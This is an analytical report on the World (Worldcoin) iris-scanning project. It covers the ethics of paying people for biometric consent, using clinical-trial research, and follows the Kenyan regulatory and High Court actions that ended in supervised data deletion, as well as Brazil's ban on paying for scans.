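The investigations by BuzzFeed News and MIT Technology Review appeared on 5 and 6 April 2022. *Worldcoin* (Hendrix, 2022) introduced interviews with both pairs of reporters and suggested that their work could serve as a case study in what not to do. BuzzFeed News relied mainly on insiders. Its reporters interviewed eight current and former operators and read internal documents and more than 100 screenshots of operators' conversations with executives. For MIT Technology Review, Guo and Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in Indonesia, Kenya, Sudan, Ghana, Chile and Norway, including people who had been scanned. They also watched a sign-up event in Indonesia and put their findings to World's chief executive, Alex Blania.

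Both teams found that people didn't know what they were agreeing to. The terms, the privacy policy and the data consent form were in English. Ángel Rodriguez, a security guard on the Santiago metro, ticked a box to accept terms he couldn't read. Nobody Guo and Renaldi interviewed had heard that they were test users, that World was using pictures of their faces and bodies to train its software, or that they could ask World to delete the pictures. World said the app and the link to the consent form only became available in late 2021, at least a year after the trials began. At a high school in West Java, the reporters watched staff sign up more than a dozen students at an event the school had approved as a cryptocurrency workshop. At least one participant was 15, below the minimum age in World's terms.

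World told BuzzFeed News that operators were there to explain the consent form in local languages. Operators, who earned money from each sign-up, were therefore responsible for telling people why they might refuse. Mtembei said the only instruction he received was to bring in more people and earn more. About 40% of those he approached worried about sharing their biometrics, and he answered as best he could. When he had raised similar worries himself, a representative referred him to a white paper that didn't exist at the time.

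The operators' contract did not guarantee that the token would ever launch, and it described the operator as a "product tester". Operators had marketing guidelines against describing the token as a great investment, yet one reported that a World representative had advised, "Just tell people it's free money". Another operator had scanned about 20 friends repeatedly one night to raise his numbers. Blania acknowledged repeat sign-ups and blamed some of them on faulty early prototypes.

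World generally answered that the problems were isolated and that a company still testing its product would make mistakes. This answer has some merit, since 35 interviews can't establish how many of 450,000 people an operator misled, and people with a grievance are more willing to talk to reporters. But the English-only forms affected everyone who couldn't read English, and the late addition of the consent link affected everyone who enrolled before late 2021, whichever operator enrolled them. Two investigations, using mostly different evidence, also found the same pattern, which makes their findings more credible.

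### Why people came, and who bought their accounts

Reporters returned to the booths after the tokens became tradable. Their report from Nairobi, Bengaluru and Hong Kong, relayed in a forum post by 0x815, found that sign-up bonuses were the main attraction in all three cities and that relatively few people knew what the project was for. This is a second-hand account of impressions from queues, so we can't use it to estimate what share of enrollees understood the deal, but it matches what people had told Guo and Renaldi. Most wanted the free money, though some were curious, hoped to get in early on the next bitcoin, or knew the operator as a cousin or classmate. Many suspected a scam but enrolled in case it wasn't one.

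Some enrollees then passed their accounts to others. The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency* describes six visits to a Singapore mall in May and June 2024. Most people in the queue were migrant workers, and an agent was helping each of them set up an account. One worker said the workers got about $45 in cash on average, apparently in return for control of the account. If he meant Singapore dollars, that was roughly 33 US dollars. A headline on BlockTempo, a Taiwanese cryptocurrency news site, described a similar black market in which Cambodians had their irises scanned for people in China, at about $30 a scan.

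Deduplication can't stop these sales, because each account was registered with a different person's irises. At the Singapore price, a buyer could control a thousand accounts for about $33,000. The buyer would profit if each account brought in more than $33, and a couple of resold concert tickets or the token grant might well do that. On websites that ask for World's face check, the buyer would also need the seller to cooperate again.

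Selling the credential is also a poor deal for the worker, because she can't simply enrol again. If she later needed it for her own bank account, she would have as much trouble replacing it as someone who had lost their phone.

In 2021, an Indonesian businessman accessed the wallets of more than 200 people who had already enrolled and stole the bitcoin they had received. World said this had happened through an early web version of the wallet and that it had found no similar fraud since the app replaced that version.

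### The argument against paid consent

Critics of the grant argue that people who enrolled for money never validly agreed. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Consent to giving up biometric data is valid only if a person gives it freely and knows what she is agreeing to.
2. A large payment to a poor person either distorts her judgement of the risks or leaves her no real choice.
3. She can't replace her irises, so she can't undo a bad decision.
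4. Her consent is therefore void.

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about whether paid consent is valid, because researchers often pay people to join clinical trials. They distinguish coercion, undue inducement and exploitation. Critics of World tend to use these terms interchangeably, although each problem calls for a different remedy.

Coercion requires something like a threat. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article about trials that deliberately infect volunteers, sets out the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test, under which a proposal is coercive if it would leave a person worse off than she would otherwise be and she has no reasonable alternative to complying. An offer of tokens does not meet the first condition, because a Kenyan who walks past the Orb is no worse off than before. The villages in West Java are a harder case, because someone who believed that the government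 was running the event might have feared losing aid by staying away. That fear could have made her choice coerced even though nobody threatened anyone.

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it corrupts the decision. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026), a medical ethics paper, distinguishes three ways this could happen: the money makes people misjudge risks, it leads them to hide facts that would disqualify them, or they can't resist it even though they don't want to take part. The second has a parallel at the Orb, when a teenager hides their age or a repeat enrollee hides an earlier enrolment to get the grant. The first and third are the claims in premise 2.

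Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. A person who fully understands a deal and gains slightly from it can still be exploited if the other side keeps nearly all the gain. The natural remedy for exploitation is to pay more, whereas the remedy for undue inducement is to pay less. A critic can consistently say that $50 was too much relative to a Nairobi wage and too little relative to what the data was worth to World, but has to decide which fault matters more before proposing a different price.

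The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argues that worries about inducement are overblown. As Al and colleagues describe his view, an ethics committee has already rejected any trial with unreasonable risks, so paying people to join an approved trial doesn't lead them into a bad bargain. If the risks are unreasonable after all, the fault is the committee's and not the payment's. This defence doesn't apply in the same form to World's early trials. World said it had carried out legal checks and a privacy assessment of its own, but these don't replace an independent committee that could have refused to let the scans go ahead.

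### Does money distort judgement?

The best evidence on whether payment distorts judgement comes from hospitals. *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* (Halpern, Volpp and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments inside two real American trials, one comparing ways to help people with depression stop smoking and the other testing a programme to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned 654 candidates for the smoking trial and 642 for the walking trial to different payments for joining, then recorded who consented.

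| Trial | Consent with no payment | Consent with the smaller payment | Consent with the larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

Payment more than doubled consent in the smoking trial and made no clear difference in the walking trial. To look for undue inducement, the researchers tested whether people who saw more risk in a trial were less likely to join, and whether payment weakened that effect. They measured the weakening as a ratio of odds. *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, a commentary on the study, gives an example in which 40% of people consent with payment, whether they see little risk or a lot. Without payment, 40% of those who see little risk consent, but only 25% of those who see a lot do. The odds of consenting are 40 to 60 (0.67)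 in the first group and 25 to 75 (0.33) in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 2.

Halpern and colleagues decided in advance that a ratio of 2 would count as undue inducement. The upper confidence limits were 1.15 for the smoking trial and 0.99 for the walking trial, so they ruled out undue inducement in both. They used the same method to test whether payment drew in poorer people more strongly, and the upper limits were again well below 2, at 1.21 and 1.26. People offered more money spent as long reading about the risks as those offered less, and understood the trial equally well.

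Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, object that the cut-off of 2 is arbitrary. Under that cut-off, a fall in unpaid consent from 40% to 25% counts as evidence of undue inducement, but a fall to 26% doesn't. How much weakening is acceptable is an ethical question that the data can't settle. The objection is right, but it matters less here because the measured limits were far below the cut-off. According to Physician's Weekly, the researchers found that cut-offs of 1.6 for smoking and 1.8 for walking would have led to the same conclusion.

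*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) looked more directly at how money changes people's thinking. In the first experiment, Ambuehl offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. Students in the main group first chose between a video giving reasons to eat the insects and one giving reasons not to. The higher offer raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%, so money did bias the information students chose. The students then saw, touched and smelled the insects and named the lowest price at which they would eat them. Judged against that price, about a fifth of choices at the $3 offer were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

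In a second experiment, German students could accept between €20 and €80 to risk losing €100, after advice from one of two computer advisers. Higher pay made them choose the adviser more likely to recommend the gamble, and made them somewhat too optimistic about winning. Mistakes became only slightly more common, while the gains grew a lot. Ambuehl concluded that however gains were weighed against losses, nothing would justify allowing the deal at low pay but forbidding it at high pay. If losses counted heavily enough, the right policy was to forbid it at any level of pay.

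This result bears on the third premise. Critics who stress that an iris is irreplaceable are in effect weighting losses very heavily. On Ambuehl's reasoning, that would support banning the scans, paid or unpaid, rather than capping the grant.

### Why hospital results may not carry over to an Orb

Relative to wages, the payments differ less than they appear to. The top payment of $500 in the smoking trial was about 40% of a month's pay at the US federal minimum wage, compared with 46% for the grant in Nairobi. But most American patients have more income or savings to fall back on than a Kenyan labourer, so the same share of a wage can matter much more to the labourer. Nobody seems to have run trials like Halpern's on people as poor as many of World's recruits. All the trials reviewed in *The effectiveness of incentives for research participation* (Abdelazeem, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) took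 place in the United States, except one in Scotland.

A bigger problem is that Halpern's test depends on people seeing a risk. Fewer than 10% of the patients in the walking trial saw any, and the researchers acknowledged that neither trial was especially dangerous. Iris enrolment has risks that are hard to picture and may not appear for years, such as a leak or a new use for the data. Payment can't make someone discount risks she has never heard of, so she would pass the test for undue inducement while knowing almost nothing about what she had agreed to.

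The hospital patients also had forms in a language they could probably read, and an ethics committee oversaw the trial. At the Orb, the person explaining the risks earned a commission. A 2026 review, *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants*, notes that trials sometimes pay recruiting staff too, but it excludes those payments to focus on the more controversial payments to participants. At the Orb, the commission looks like a bigger danger than the grant that encourages people to enrol, because it gives operators a reason to keep them from learning why they might refuse.

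Doctors and researchers who run infection trials in poorer countries have faced a similar question. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports that many interviewees worried about undue inducement and thought poverty could change how people see a payment. Some of them still thought this shouldn't rule out payment.

Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Halpern's data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and white patients. This is good for medicine, since treatments should be tested on the people who will use them. World could similarly argue that a network for everyone needs members from everywhere. But the finding also suggests that payment can bring in groups who would otherwise have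 stayed away, possibly for good reasons.

### When an offer is too good to refuse

Suppose a woman understands the risks and dislikes the idea of a company keeping data about her eyes, but enrols because she needs 7,000 shillings for rent. Her judgement is sound, and the objection is that she didn't really choose. Al and colleagues think this is the kind of inducement to worry about. They argue that the decision stops being her own if she would feel alienated from it when she looked back at how she came to make it. They propose measuring this through regret and dropout, and suggest limiting incentives in medical trials to €100 until there is better evidence. They also accept that what counts as a large sum varies between groups, so the Kenyan grant could be too large even though it was worth only about half that limit.

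It is hard to tell whether people regret being scanned by World. BuzzFeed News quotes a user who, after waiting more than three months, asked an operator, "what did you do with our eyes?" That sounds like regret about the scan, but most of the anger in the messages was about money that hadn't arrived, and those users might have been content if World had paid. Dropout is also weak evidence of regret, because a person can delete the app while the system still recognises her eyes.

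The argument that poverty leaves someone no real choice also has a problem. The woman owed rent before the Orb came to her neighbourhood, and taking the offer away would leave her with one less way to pay it. If poverty alone made consent invalid, poor people couldn't validly accept most jobs either. Her need gives World more bargaining power than it would have with a richer person, and World may be wrong to use it. That would make the deal exploitative, but a person can validly agree to an unfair deal.

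Guo and Renaldi make a good case that this kind of data collection is exploitative, concluding that it is cheaper and easier where people have little money and few legal protections. World used early enrollees' pictures to train its algorithms, and in 2022 most of these people held a token with no market price in return. That was hardly an irresistibly large payment, so the objection that they knew and received too little is much stronger in their case than the objection that World paid them too much.

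People can validly consent to things they can't undo, such as donating a kidney, but doctors first explain carefully what will happen. Because an iris can't be replaced, a company that scans irises also has to meet a higher standard of information than it would if the consequences were temporary. World's trials fell far below that standard. Kenya's High Court took a similar view in a 2025 judgment, which counted the absence of informed consent among the reasons the collection was unlawful (Kenya Law, 2025).

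Many of the people enrolled before the 2023 launch did not give valid consent, mainly because they weren't informed. For later enrollees, payment alone is a reason to doubt their consent but not enough to invalidate it. A programmer in Buenos Aires who read the terms and took the tokens made a valid choice, but a labourer who enrolled because an operator called it free money probably did not. World's records may not distinguish the two cases.

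### What defenders of payment say

The most practical objection to banning payment is that a ban hurts the people it's meant to protect. They lose half a month's minimum wage, and if enrolment continues without payment, World gets the same data for free. Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch similarly argue that ethics committees in medicine should ask whether payments are high enough instead of assuming they are too high.

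Al and colleagues answer that this confuses two kinds of payment. Compensation is owed to people for their time and burdens, so paying too little can be exploitative. An incentive is an extra payment meant only to persuade them to take part, and nobody is owed one. The distinction works well enough for a trial that lists the two separately, but World's grant is harder to classify. World presents it as each person's share of a new currency and denies that it is buying data, so by its own account the grant isn't compensation. But if the data has value and the enrollee bears a lasting risk, she is owed compensation, and a ban on payment would deny it to her.

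Nobody knows how much an enrollee would be owed. Investors valued World at $3 billion in early 2022, when it had enrolled 450,000 people, or nearly $6,700 per person. That figure doesn't measure what one iris was worth, because investors were paying for a future network rather than the scans World already had. Still, the gap between $6,700 and a $20 voucher shows why enrollees might think they got a small share.

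World argues that enrollees do share in the gains. Blania told BuzzFeed News that giving a token to as many people as possible makes it more useful and so raises its price. An early enrollee who keeps her tokens would then gain along with the investors, much as an early employee gains from shares. World also told Guo and Renaldi that its most active users chose to keep their tokens.

Comparing the tokens to shares is weak for a person who enrolled to buy lunch, because she has to sell at once, often to someone who knows the market better, and gives up any later rise in price. Most of the people Guo and Renaldi interviewed wanted cash. The tokens weren't divided equally either, since World had set aside about a fifth of them for its staff and investors. A share in a network could be a fair reward, but it favours people who can wait to sell, and most of the poorest recruits couldn't.

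Another reply is that people take risks for money every day. Construction workers and delivery riders accept a chance of serious injury, and nobody considers their contracts void. Emanuel observes that daily life would look very different without inducements to do things we would rather not do. Al and colleagues respond that most jobs call for some skill, while a trial participant lets others use her body. That distinction seems weak, because plenty of jobs need little skill and wear out the body. Their stronger argument is that bodily integrity calls for a higher standard of consent. A worker can also quit a dangerous job and is often entitled to compensation for an injury, whereas an enrollee can't take back her iris scan and would struggle to prove years later which company had leaked it.

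Defenders also object that a cap on payment is paternalistic. *Compensation for cures*, which argues for paying a premium to volunteers in infection trials, questions whether experts are better placed than the volunteer to decide how much money is too much for her. But it accepts that desperation or deception can invalidate consent, and it defends payment on the condition that people understand the risks and appropriate checks are in place. The field operation of 2021 and 2022 didn't meet these sensible conditions.

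Together, the two sides' arguments support three changes, whatever the right size of the grant. World could pay operators by the hour, so that they don't lose money when someone declines the scan. It could give people the terms in their own language some days before the scan. It could also pay people for the visit whether or not they agree to the scan, which would compensate them for their time without paying them to consent. Paying for visits would cost more and attract people who only want the money, but it would show how many wanted the credential.

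### Free of charge, but required

If a regulator bans the grant, only willing people will enrol, as long as people can do without the credential. But World has begun to sell the credential to businesses that many people can't easily avoid. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools launched in October 2026 to help banks stop fraud, which combine liveness checks with cryptographic credentials and checks on AI agents.

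Suppose a bank in Nairobi tells its customers to get a Proof of Human at an Orb or lose their accounts. On Wertheimer's test, this could be coercive even though the paid offer wasn't. A customer who refuses ends up worse off than before, and if the other banks have the same rule, she has no reasonable alternative. She would be less free under this rule than under the paid offer. The test is less clear for someone opening her first account, because she loses nothing she already had. But her position could be just as bad, since she may be unable to receive wages without an account.

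Nothing in the October launch suggests that banks are about to require a scan to keep an account, and a bank that accepts one of World's weaker checks leaves its customers a choice. Pressure to enrol would build gradually, because each additional enrollee makes the credential slightly more useful to require. People who accepted the grant in 2023 have therefore made refusal slightly harder for those who turned it down. An enrollee can consent to the risk to her own data, but not for a neighbour who may later need a scan to keep her account. Governments can apply far more pressure by tying an ID to public services.

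Whether people enrol freely when they aren't paid therefore depends mostly on what happens to those who refuse. A bank that wanted real consent would offer a second way to prove the same thing, such as visiting a branch with an identity card, and would make it about as quick and cheap as the Orb. If the alternative took three weeks and a day off work, most customers would choose the scan, and the bank's accurate record of their agreement wouldn't show that they had agreed freely.

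## Kenya: from suspension to court-ordered deletion

World was scanning irises in Kenya by 31 May 2021, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Kenya's data protection authority, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, found out in March 2022. In January 2026, it announced that World had deleted the biometric data.

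### Two instructions to stop

*Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (KEHC 5629 of 2025), the High Court of Kenya's main judgment in the case, sets out the authority's sworn account of its dealings with Tools for Humanity. In April 2022 the authority asked the company what legal basis it had for collecting biometrics and sending them abroad. The company described a field test to train its software, followed by normal operation, and in June its lawyers sent an impact assessment. The authority still couldn't tell which company had contracted with which, or whether people had validly agreed to the transfer of their data. On 23 June it told the company to restrict its processing of data about people in Kenya.

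That letter was the first instruction to stop. A second, stronger instruction on 30 May 2023 told both the American company and its German subsidiary to stop collection immediately. Warnings had begun eleven months before May 2023.

In July 2022 the company replied to the first letter that it had stopped all Orb sign-ups, but it kept its app and the operators' portal running and called a 60-day delay disproportionate. On 14 September, after 83 days had passed, its lawyers emailed that it would go ahead with processing. The restriction still applied then, unless the company had given a lawful basis. The 2025 judgment paraphrases the restriction as lasting until 60 days had passed or the company had given a lawful basis, which would have let the company resume from 22 August. But an earlier High Court of Kenya ruling, *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation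 (Worldcoin)* (2024), quotes the letter itself, which ends "whichever is later".

On 5 September 2022 the authority rejected the company's attempt to cite several legal grounds at once, because Kenyan regulations allow only one for each use of the data. It also said the company couldn't rely on legal duties that didn't exist yet, or on a legitimate interest that it could pursue by less intrusive means.

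On 15 September, one day after the lawyers' email, the authority nevertheless registered the German subsidiary as a data controller, a body that decides why and how to process personal data. The American company got its own certificate in April 2023. According to allAfrica, Immaculate Kassait, the Data Protection Commissioner, later argued that a registration certificate did not authorise the processing. This legal distinction is sensible, but the authority had given official papers to a company that had just said it would disregard an instruction.

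### The crowds of August 2023

World responded to the second instruction in June 2023, arguing that its contract with users gave it a lawful basis, that face images were not sensitive data and that Orb operators did not process data because they never had access to it. It launched publicly in July. On 28 July the Commissioner advised Kenyans to make sure they were properly informed before giving up sensitive data.

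Large crowds came to the Kenyatta International Convention Centre in Nairobi anyway. World told JURIST that tens of thousands of people had queued over three days and that it had temporarily paused scanning to control the crowds (*Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns*, 2023). The government suspended the project on 2 August, and the authority opened a formal investigation the same day. CIPIT reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch. That figure probably includes people scanned since 2021, because it is hard to reconcile with queues of tens of thousands.

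On 14 August a High Court judge barred World from collecting more data or processing the data it already held. The authority cancelled both certificates on 5 September and served an enforcement notice on the companies the next day. Its requirements included simplifying the consent process, keeping operators from handling recruits' phones, and getting explicit consent before sending sensitive data abroad. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in ODPC investigation into Worldcoin operations in Kenya* adds that the authority suspended operations for 12 months or until the companies complied.

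A parliamentary committee called for a tougher response on 27 September. It reported that World had started before applying for registration and continued after being told to stop, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ad Hoc Committee Report on inquiry into Worldcoin activities in Kenya*. The committee also objected to the currency, calling the aim of decentralising money a threat to statehood. It made 11 recommendations, according to The Sharp Daily, including disabling World's online platforms and blacklisting the IP addresses of its websites.

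The committee also blamed the government. Walubengo writes that it found fault with every agency concerned, and Nation's *MPs censure CS Eliud Owalo over misleading report on Worldcoin* reports that the committee censured the technology minister for misleading the country about World's activities. IAPP's *Parliament orders halt on Worldcoin's Kenya services* noted that World's online services were still available to Kenyans at that point. The suspension had closed the scanning sites, but people could still use the app.

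### The preservation order

The authority had meanwhile asked the High Court to make the companies keep their Kenyan data while investigations continued. The companies replied that the request was pointless because they had ceased operations and the data was not at risk. They also pointed to a second case about the same matters, which five Kenyan organisations had brought later in August 2023.

Judge Kanyi Kimondo granted the order on 25 January 2024. It covered data collected between 19 April 2022 and 8 August 2023, so it left out the earliest scans. Kimondo accepted the company's promise never to sell users' data, but doubted that all the participants had given full or informed consent. He also said the authority had registered the companies without proper checks, and called its later cancellation and enforcement notice "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence". He wrote that by the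 time the authority acted, the data was beyond its reach.

The criticism is fair about the certificate but less fair about the rest of the authority's conduct. The authority questioned the company within weeks of discovering the project. Twelve weeks before issuing the first certificate, it told the company to restrict processing.

### Where the data was

Reports differ on where the Kenyan data went. According to CIPIT, Parliament found that World stored it with Amazon Web Services in South Africa. Nation's *Worldcoin: Intrigues of data privacy* says it went to servers in Germany.

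The best evidence of where the data was stored is a letter of 1 September 2023 from the company's chief legal officer, which Kimondo cites. According to the letter, the iris codes were stored in the United States, and the face and iris images in either Italy or South Africa, depending on which connection was faster at sign-up. Some of the images were therefore stored in South Africa. The letter doesn't list Germany as a storage site, though World could have moved data there later. World's consent form names Germany, the United States, India, Japan and the United Kingdom as destinations for images used to train its software.

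According to the same letter, World was holding face and iris images on two continents. Some recruits had probably heard otherwise. Sense Marketing, an agency that recruited people in shopping malls, told the court it had understood that all scans were deleted after verification.

### The criminal inquiry ends

Police investigated World separately and sent their file to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who closed the inquiry without further action. The Sharp Daily dated the closure to June 2024. That report and *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) both say it cleared the way for World's return. The closure removed the threat of prosecution, but World still had no registration certificates, and the organisations' case was still pending.

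### Why organisations with no irises could sue

The applicants were the Katiba Institute (which works on constitutional law), the Law Society of Kenya, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the International Commission of Jurists and the African Center for Open Governance. They sued the Worldcoin Foundation in the Cayman Islands, World Assets in the British Virgin Islands, two Tools for Humanity companies and Platinum De Plus, a Kenyan agency that recruited for World.

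The companies argued that the organisations had to complain to the Commissioner before going to court. Kenyan law normally requires people to use other remedies first. But only a data subject, a living person whose data is at issue, can lodge a complaint under the Data Protection Act, so the organisations could not. Judge Roselyne Aburili held that nobody has to exhaust a remedy that isn't open to them. The High Court had read the Act the same way in 2021, in a case about the government's Huduma Namba ID cards.

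World's better reply was that the organisations could have asked the Commissioner to investigate on her own initiative. Aburili didn't address this argument separately. The argument probably wouldn't have changed the result, because asking an official to investigate is weaker than having a right to a decision, and the Commissioner was already investigating.

The companies also said the organisations lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. Kenya's 2010 constitution lets any person, including an association, sue in the public interest over a breach of rights. Aburili wrote that "only strangers in Jerusalem" could be unaware that these groups litigate for the public. The rule matters here because a labourer with tokens worth 7,000 shillings had little reason to sue four foreign companies, and the applicants told the court that World's privacy policy sent disputes to arbitration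 outside Kenya.

### How judicial review reached private companies

Courts use judicial review to decide whether a body, usually a public one, exercised its power lawfully. Platinum De Plus argued that the procedure couldn't apply to it because it wasn't a public body. Aburili disagreed. Kenya's Bill of Rights binds private persons as well as the state, and the constitution lists judicial review among the remedies for a breach. The statute on fair administrative action also covers private persons whose actions affect other people's legal rights.

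Late in the case, the foreign companies objected that nobody had obtained permission to serve court papers on them abroad. Aburili rejected the objection because they had agents in Kenya, and their Nairobi lawyers had filed documents and argued the case without protest. Her reasoning would be harder to apply to a company that enrolled Kenyans through a phone app and had no local staff or lawyers.

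### The five grounds

**Registration.** The Act requires data controllers, and the processors that handle data on their behalf, to register before they start work. Aburili found that all five companies had started before registering. The two Tools for Humanity companies later registered as controllers. The Worldcoin Foundation said its July 2023 application was still pending.

The companies said they had submitted an impact assessment in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023, and that the applicants hadn't identified any defect in it. Justice Aburili found in a single sentence that the companies had failed to carry out the assessment the Act requires, without discussing the one they had submitted. The finding is sound for the early scans, because the law requires the assessment before processing and World submitted its assessment more than a year after scanning began. For later scans,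 the finding depends on the authority's view that the assessment was inadequate, which Aburili didn't examine in detail.

World maintained that people took part voluntarily and were fully informed, and that it did not pay ordinary money for their data. Platinum De Plus added that users could withdraw and have their data deleted. Aburili found that the consent was not free, specific or informed.

Her strongest reason rests on a government team's finding that some of World's staff installed the app on recruits' phones, accepted the terms for them and scanned their irises without properly explaining why. Under Kenyan law, consent requires a statement or clear affirmative act by the person whose data it is. If a staff member taps "I agree", the recruit hasn't performed that act, whether or not the recruit was paid.

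According to the authority, the consent form also used a single consent for several purposes, including comparing iris codes, training AI on iris images and training staff. A person couldn't accept the first and refuse the others. Aburili held that a single consent can't cover a broad and indefinite range of uses.

Her reasoning about the tokens is less careful. She wrote that recruits might feel pressed to agree so they could get the reward, and that poor people who didn't know their rights could find it irresistible. She concluded from these possibilities that consent was not free, and called the tokens an attempt to get round the law by "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". She cited no evidence from recruits about how the money had affected them. The facts about the agents and the form would have invalidated many of the consents on their own, so the outcome doesn't depend on her view of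 payment.

Aburili read the Act as prohibiting transfers of data abroad unless the Commissioner has found that the receiving country protects data adequately. She saw no evidence that the companies had met this requirement. The authority argued that the companies were responsible for showing that safeguards existed and had not done so.

Kenya requires communications equipment to pass an official check, called type approval, before anyone imports or uses it. World said the Orb didn't need approval, but the Communications Authority said it did and that nobody had applied. Aburili accepted the Authority's position without analysing whether an iris camera counts as communications equipment, a point World could reasonably have contested.

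### What the judge ordered and refused

The High Court of Kenya's own copy of its judgment in *Judicial Review Application No. E119 of 2023* lists five requests. Justice Aburili granted three of them on 5 May 2025.

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Prohibit the five companies and their agents from collecting, processing or transferring Kenyan Orb data without an adequate impact assessment, or with consent induced by Worldcoin tokens; prohibit the Foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus from doing so without registration | Granted |
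| Quash World's decision to collect, process or transfer the data without an adequate assessment and with consent induced by tokens | Granted |
| Direct the Commissioner to cancel the two Tools for Humanity certificates | Refused, because she had cancelled them in September 2023 |
| Compel the five companies to erase the Kenyan biometric data permanently within seven days, under the Commissioner's supervision | Granted |
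| Direct the minister to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data and file them within 12 months | Refused |

Each party paid its own costs. The applicants hadn't asked for compensation, so the people whose data World had taken unlawfully received none from this case.

Aburili refused the request for guidelines, the only request aimed at companies in general, because the authority had shown that it was already seeking legislation on commercial use and that the Act needed amendment. Without the guidelines, the next company to offer Kenyans money for biometrics would face the same broad rules that World had faced.

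The orders don't ban iris scanning. World could return if it completed an adequate assessment, registered properly, made no token payments and complied with the rest of Kenyan law. Some press reports misstated the orders. CoinGeek's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease biometric data collection* said that the judge had revoked World's registration, and Techpoint Africa described the prohibition as unconditional.

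Whether it could pay people in shillings is less clear. The prohibition mentions only cryptocurrency, but in the reasoning Aburili also questions "financial or material incentives" for sensitive data. A cash grant would comply with the literal wording but would probably lead to another lawsuit.

### Supervised deletion

The seven days ran out on 12 May 2025, but deletion took much longer. According to Kagonye, Kassait told a parliamentary committee that month that her office had engaged World about the deletion. Nation reports that by November officials from her office had travelled to Germany to supervise it. The High Court then directed the authority to file a written confirmation and publish it.

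The earlier preservation order may explain part of the delay. Aburili's orders required the companies to destroy data that Kimondo had told them to keep, and didn't mention his order. The later direction refers to the authority as "the applicant", its role in Kimondo's case, so the authority had probably gone back to that court to resolve the conflict.

The authority's public notice is dated 20 January 2026. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the authority concluded World had fully complied. The Katiba Institute welcomed the result, and its director, Nora Mbagathi, said that Africa in particular is treated as "an extractable data source".

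Outsiders mostly have to rely on the authority's word that the data was deleted. The passages Kagonye quotes confirm that the company deleted all biometric data from "Kenyan citizens", but don't give the number of records, the servers involved or the method of deletion. The court's order covered data subjects in Kenya, who would include foreign residents. An official in Germany could have watched an engineer delete records stored in several countries, but that wouldn't have ruled out a forgotten backup.

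The order is limited to biometric data, so some other traces fall outside it. According to Kimondo's ruling, wallet addresses and World IDs were partly on a blockchain, a shared public ledger designed to be permanent. The order also does not mention software already trained on Kenyan irises. If World had converted the Kenyan iris codes into secret shares after its 2024 redesign, it would have had to delete the shares as well.

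A Kenyan scanned in 2023 could partly test the deletion without relying on the authority by trying to enrol at an Orb in another country. If World refused her as a duplicate, some version of her iris code would probably have survived. If it accepted her, its matching system no longer recognised her, though old images could still exist. The test would also require her to give World a new scan.

Reports of the deletion in January 2026 mention no appeal against the judgment. World's operations in Kenya were still suspended in late 2025, more than two years after it called the pause temporary. Its June 2026 plan to concentrate on five countries, none in Africa, makes an early return unlikely.

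## Suspensions and bans outside Kenya

Brazil's data protection authority ordered World to stop paying people for scans more than three months before Kenya's High Court barred World from using tokens to obtain consent. Authorities in Colombia, the Philippines, Thailand, Indonesia and the Dominican Republic have also halted some or all of World's work. Most of them objected to the payments, but they imposed different remedies. Brazil let World keep scanning unpaid volunteers, while Colombia closed the operation permanently and ordered World to erase the data it had collected.

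### Brazil bans the payment and leaves the scan legal

Brazil's authority, the ANPD, opened an inspection of World on 11 November 2024. According to one director's written vote, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025), the ANPD had been worried about Orb sites clustered in outlying districts with many low-income passers-by, poor explanations of how World would use the data, and media coverage about earning money from an iris scan. On 23 January 2025 the head of inspection ordered World to stop giving cryptocurrency or any other compensation for World IDs based on scans of people in Brazil.

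World appealed four days later, which suspended the order until the board of directors rejected the appeal on 10 February. Miriam Wimmer, the director who wrote the leading vote, reasoned that the company interfered with each person's decision by paying them, so the consent wasn't free. She thought the interference would be stronger the poorer the person was. She also found signs that many people didn't know World was using their data to build a global digital identity, which suggested to her that they had agreed only for the money.

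Wimmer's view of payment goes further than the research on inducement, but the board didn't need to prove it, because a preventive measure requires only a risk of serious harm that would be hard to undo. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, points out that the full inspection could still end with a finding that the consent was valid.

On 6 March, World told the ANPD that it had changed its procedures and would start scanning again on the 25th. It had translated its websites into Portuguese and built a mini-app to explain the service. Staff at the Orbs would no longer discuss the tokens. To get tokens, people would have to install a separate mini-app, which would release the tokens gradually as they used the service. Director Iagê Miola welcomed the better information, but noted that World would still be paying people. The board had told it to stop the payments, and it had only put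 a "layer of distance" between the payment and the scan.

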